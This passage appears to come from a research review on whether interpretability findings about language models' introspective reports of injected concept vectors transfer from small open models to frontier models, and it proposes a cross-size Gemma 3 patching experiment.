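Without distillation, researchers can still learn something about a frontier model from a small one if both produce their self-reports in the same way. Barez and colleagues call the risk of assuming this the proxy fidelity problem. Two networks can give the same outputs through different internal algorithms, and a mechanism missing from the stand-in may still exist in the target. They write about transcoders and similar approximations, but the same reasoning applies to a 4-billion-parameter model used as a stand-in for Claude.

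Four things might carry over from one size to another, listed here from the least specific to the most:

- the behaviour: both models can report an injection;
- the division of labour: both models notice an injection in one step and name or locate it in another;
- the type of component: both models use attention heads, or both use MLP features, for the same step;
- the specific features: a particular head or feature in one model has a counterpart in the other.

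Of the four, the behaviour has the most support. Every model above 1 billion parameters that Hahami and colleagues tested could locate injections better than chance, and Claude Opus 4.1 could sometimes name the injected concept. The details vary much more between models. Gemma3-27B did best with concrete things and Opus 4.1 with abstract nouns, and a document that helped a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model detect injections made Llama-3.3-70B worse at it. Evidence for the other three has to come from examining the models' internals.

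### Circuits for simpler tasks

No published study appears to have traced one self-knowledge mechanism through several sizes of a single model family. Zou and colleagues found gate and router heads in models with 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters, but each model came from a different family. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained eight models to report their own activations, such as the value of one MLP neuron at a given word. They analyzed attention heads mainly in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Some heads attended to the target word when the researchers set the neuron to a large value. These heads resemble gate heads in that respect, although this model had learned the task through training.

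Comparisons are cleaner on simpler tasks, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) found that larger Pythia models also use the 160-million-parameter model's algorithm for this task. Three kinds of attention head took part at every size, but a fourth, which responds to repeated words, was missing from the smallest model's circuit.

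Another well-studied circuit consists of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found 3 to 11 of these heads in models from 124 million to 1 billion parameters. The number of induction heads did not scale with the total number of attention heads. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B each had three, although OLMo has twice as many attention heads overall.

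*Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) uses a smaller model's circuit to predict which components matter in a larger one. The predictions worked best from a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to a 3-billion-parameter one. They were worse for larger gaps in size and for Qwen 2.5 models. Some predicted circuits reproduced the larger model's behaviour more faithfully than circuits found by analysing that model directly.

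These results are encouraging for models of neighbouring sizes, but they provide little evidence about whether a mechanism found at 4 billion parameters holds in a frontier model. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) reviews earlier attempts on larger models. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the standard methods still located the important components, but researchers only partly understood what those components represented. Later work found that circuits in larger models are denser and harder to isolate.

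### The two introspection circuits side by side

The two existing accounts of how untrained models report injections seem to disagree about the type of component. Zou and colleagues attribute the reports of their three models to attention heads. In Gemma3-27B, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found no attention head that mattered alone and attributes detection mainly to MLP features. But the studies differ in much more than the size of the models:

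| | Zou and colleagues | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3-4B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B | Gemma3-27B |
| Task | Choose one of ten positions or "none" | Say yes or no, then name the concept |
| Layer of injection | First or fourth | 37 of 62 in most experiments |
| Tokens with the injection | One, earlier in the prompt | All, from just before the question through the reply |
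| Tests of attention | Every head alone, and sets of 32 heads | Whole layers one at a time, and 50 heads alone |
| Tests of MLPs | None | Whole layers and individual features |
| Main components | 32 gate heads, 1 or 2 router heads | 200 gate features, 441,000 evidence carriers |

Most of the contrast may come from which tokens received the injection. Zou and colleagues disturbed one token and read the answer at a later one. Only attention moves information between positions, so some attention heads had to be involved. In the Gemma3-27B experiment, the vector was also present at the last token of the prompt, where the answer begins, so an MLP layer could respond to it there without attention.

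Larger models also depend on attention when the injection stops early. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues switched the injection off before asking about it, so it could affect the answer only through stored keys and values, which attention heads read. It still affected the answer in models with 32, 70 and 72 billion parameters. Similarly, Qwen3-235B detected injections about as often when Lederman and Mahowald stopped them at the end of the prompt as when they did not. Some heads must carry the signal at every size, but nobody has identified which ones do so in these models.

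The methods also differ, and testing heads one at a time can miss a group like the gate heads. For each of the 50 heads in Gemma3-27B, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell detected concepts from missed ones, using the residual stream just before the head's contribution and just after it. On average, the contribution lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. This shows that no single head explains why the model detects "garlic" and misses "pillows", but heads may still play a part in detection.

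Information about an injection can also be highly redundant. In their earlier study of Llama-3.1-8B, Hahami and colleagues measured how accurately each attention head reflected the location of an injection, and all 32 heads in layer 3 reached 100%. If many heads carry the same information, removing one changes very little.

Depth is a further obstacle. Zou and colleagues found Gemma-3-12B's gate heads in layers 21 to 28 of 48. The same relative depth in Gemma-3-27B would be about layers 27 to 36 of 62. Heads in those layers could not have responded to an injection at layer 37, and the 50 heads that researchers tested in the 27B model were all in layers 38 to 61. The researchers also injected at layer 29, which leaves most of the 27 to 36 range able to respond. Removing whole attention layers still had little effect, and the layer 45 MLP still mattered most. This is better evidence of a real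 difference from the 12B model, although the researchers removed only one layer at a time.

Even within one model, the circuit can change when the task changes. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task. In 86 pairs, only one variant's circuit also explained the other variant, and in 7 pairs neither did. In the remaining 43 pairs (32%), both circuits transferred. Choosing a position and answering yes or no probably differ more than most of these variants do.

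The design of the attention heads does not explain the contrast, because all four models in the table share keys and values between heads. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that changing one head altered the answer in up to 43% to 63% of cases in models where every head had its own keys and values, but in only 20% in models where several heads shared them. Older circuit research relied mostly on models with separate keys and values, which is a reason for caution about the encouraging results on simpler tasks.

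Model size could still explain the difference. A larger model may make the decision in its MLP layers rather than in attention because it has more features for recognizing an unusual activation. But the present evidence cannot show this, because neither study ran its tests on the other's task, and Zou and colleagues did not test MLPs.

### An experiment across one family

Gemma 3 is the natural choice for a direct comparison because it already includes one model from each study. Researchers could use the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions, all of which have published transcoders, and run three set-ups on each:

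- A: the model chooses which of ten earlier tokens received an injection, or answers "none";
- B: the injection is the same as in A, but the model only says whether there was one;
- C: the model answers the same question as in B, but the injection covers every token up to the end of the prompt.

A and B differ only in the question, and B and C differ only in where the injection is. Each set-up would run once with an injection early in the network and once with one about 60% of the way through, for 18 combinations in total. The injection strength should be relative to the length of each model's activations, as in Zou and colleagues' experiments.

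For every combination, the researchers would copy the outputs of a set of attention heads from an injected run into a clean one, then do the same with a set of MLP features. They would choose both sets with the same kind of joint search and compare them with random sets of equal size. The effect of each set is the share of the reports it restores:

share = (patched rate − clean rate) / (injected rate − clean rate)

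If a model claims an injection on 2% of clean trials, 42% of injected trials and 22% of patched trials, the set restores half of the effect. The possible explanations predict different results:

| Result | Likely explanation for the contrast |
|---|---|
| Heads restore more in B and MLP features in C, at every size | The tokens with the injection |
| Heads restore more in A and MLP features in B, at every size | The task |
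| Heads restore more in the smaller models and MLP features in the largest, within the same set-up | Size |
| Sets of heads restore a large share everywhere, but single heads restore little | The method |

Several of these could be true at once. The heads might also work through the MLPs, carrying the disturbance to the last token, where MLP features determine whether the model reports it. To test this, researchers could patch the heads while holding the later MLP outputs at their clean values. If the reports disappeared, the two published circuits would appear to be parts of one path.

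Researchers need to choose the size of the head sets in advance. The 32 gate heads in Gemma-3-12B are 4.2% of its heads, and the same share of Gemma-3-27B's 1,984 heads would be about 83. The induction results suggest that a fixed number is sometimes enough, so testing sets of both 32 and 83 heads in the larger model would be sensible.

The main practical risk is that the 4-billion-parameter model fails set-ups B and C. The researchers could then measure the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" instead of using its answers. If injections moved that gap no more than they did on matched control questions, the researchers would have no mechanism to compare at that size.

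### A signal that fades in the last layers

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested the 70- and 72-billion-parameter models and found the same late drop in preference for "yes" as in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. In models with more layers, the layer with the most information about the concept was deeper.

Lederman and Mahowald found the same kind of damping in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They looked only at injection trials where the models answered "no". In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, then fell in the late layers. On plain factual questions, injections lowered the ratio, so a general push toward "yes" does not explain the rise.

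Five models from two families therefore show the pattern, including one mixture-of-experts model. But all of them have at least 32 billion parameters, so researchers cannot assume that small models show it too. Hahami and colleagues provide the closest comparison. They applied the logit lens to Llama-3.1-8B's answers about which sentence contained an injection. With an injection at layer 2, the correct answer ranked first 28% of the time at layer 4 and 60% at layer 12, then levelled off at 72% by layer 20. They report no late drop. But the model had no "none" option, so a habit of denying injections would not have affected its answers. Repeating the analysis on Zou and colleagues' task, which has that option, would show whether models with 4 to 12 billion parameters also suppress a signal they carry.

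It is also unclear whether the same components cause the damping in each model. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that the gate features of Gemma3-27B, which push toward "no" by default, are a plausible counterpart to the damping in their models, but they have not tested this. The depths do not match well. Gemma's most important gate is 73% of the way through the network, which is about where the preference for "yes" first appears in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. That preference fades only in the last 5% of the network. Gemma's later gates, which occur as late as layer 61 of 62, would be better candidates.

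*Convergence Without Understanding* gives a more general reason to expect differences. It compared how different models represent the same inputs, on a scale where 1 means the same structure. Similarity averaged 0.875 in the layers before a model settles on its answer and 0.274 in the layers after. The paper concludes that findings about late layers are unlikely to transfer between models. Several models could show the same damping but produce it in different ways.

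### Noticing apart from naming

The split between abilities also appears in models of many sizes. In the small models, reporting an injection and locating it depend on different attention heads. In Gemma3-27B, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, detecting an injection is separable from naming the injected concept. Lindsey saw a related split in Claude Opus 4.1, where injections in late layers sometimes made the model mention the concept without recognizing that a thought had been injected.

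However, the small-model evidence is about locating an injection, not naming a concept, and the two tasks may rely on different mechanisms. The separation between detecting an injection and identifying it may also result partly from the questions asked. Any system that has to decide both whether something happened and what it was could use separate steps, so a match here is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than a match in a less predictable detail.

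The most effective depth for injections is one such detail, and it depends on the model and on whether researchers count detections or correct names. Opus 4.1 detected and named the most concepts with injections about two-thirds of the way through its layers. Qwen3-235B named the most at layer 70, a roughly comparable depth, but detected the most at layer 30. Llama 3.1 405B did best on both measures at layer 30.

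Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results across 24 prompts are the clearest sign that a mechanism may differ between small and large models. In the 32-billion-parameter model, prompts that increased detection also tended to increase information about the concept, with a correlation of 0.68. In the two larger models, the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.19, neither statistically significant. Detecting a concept and identifying it might share a mechanism in the smaller model but rely on separate ones in larger models.

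Twenty-four prompts are too few to establish such a change. The uncertainty in a correlation r based on n independent prompts follows from

z = ½ · ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

The 95% interval is about 0.38 to 0.85 for the correlation of 0.68 and about −0.19 to 0.58 for the correlation of 0.23, so the two overlap. The true uncertainty is larger, because many of the 24 prompts share a description or document and are not independent. The larger models' results also come from fewer versions of each concept vector, which adds noise and tends to weaken a correlation.

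A correlation across prompts also does not require a shared mechanism, because a good prompt might make the model more likely to answer questions about its own state, which would help both abilities. In Gemma3-27B, the correlation across concepts depended on the layer of injection, so injection depth would have to match before a difference between models with 32 and 70 billion parameters could be attributed to size.

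### What a transferred circuit would have to predict

A small-model circuit should count as transferred only if it lets researchers predict something about a frontier model that they do not already know and would not expect without the circuit. A prediction that Claude detects injections best in the second half of the network would not qualify, because Lindsey has already reported this for most of the models he tested.

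Crossed patching is a better test. When Zou and colleagues gave the gate and router heads conflicting positions, the small models named the router's position 8 to 13 times as often as the gate's. If a frontier model works the same way, the same search should find a set of gate heads in its middle layers and a few router heads somewhat later, and crossed patching should favour the router's position by a similar margin. If the model named both positions about equally often, its gate and router heads would not divide the work in the same way as those in the small models.

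The circuit also implies that localization should fail for injections that enter after the router heads' layer, because the heads cannot read them. These heads are 53% to 67% of the way through the small models. A frontier model with the same design should localize later injections little better than chance, even if it can still detect them when they cover the last token. The heads' depth is only an upper limit on where localization works, because Llama-3.1-8B already failed to pick out an altered sentence for injections beyond layer 8.

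A prediction from Gemma3-27B would have to describe what a feature does, since the feature number 9959 applies only to that network. The frontier model should have features that push toward "no" by default and become less active as an injection grows in either direction. Returning them to their normal values should remove most detections but preserve most of the model's ability to name the concept when asked to assume an injection. Features that showed only the predicted activity pattern would be a weak match, because many features in a large network might show it by chance.

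Finding the same mechanism in a larger model would still show only how that model reports injected states. In Tang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model, the heads that helped report natural activations overlapped with those that helped report artificially changed ones, but more heads contributed to the natural reports. Removing the heads most important for natural reports damaged reports of changed activations more than removing the heads most important for changed activations damaged natural reports. A circuit that researchers find by injecting concepts may therefore cover only part of what a model uses to report its ordinary states, even in the small model where they found it.

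Llama 3.1 405B would be a good model for testing these predictions before asking a developer to test them on a closed model. It has 16,128 attention heads, so the share that formed the gate in the small models would be about 450 to 680 heads. Researchers should predict whether the gate will have that many heads or closer to 32. Results from Qwen3-235B would be harder to interpret because it is a mixture of experts. As Barez and colleagues point out, patching one layer of such a model can change which experts run in later layers, so a prediction might fail because of this rerouting even if the circuit is present.
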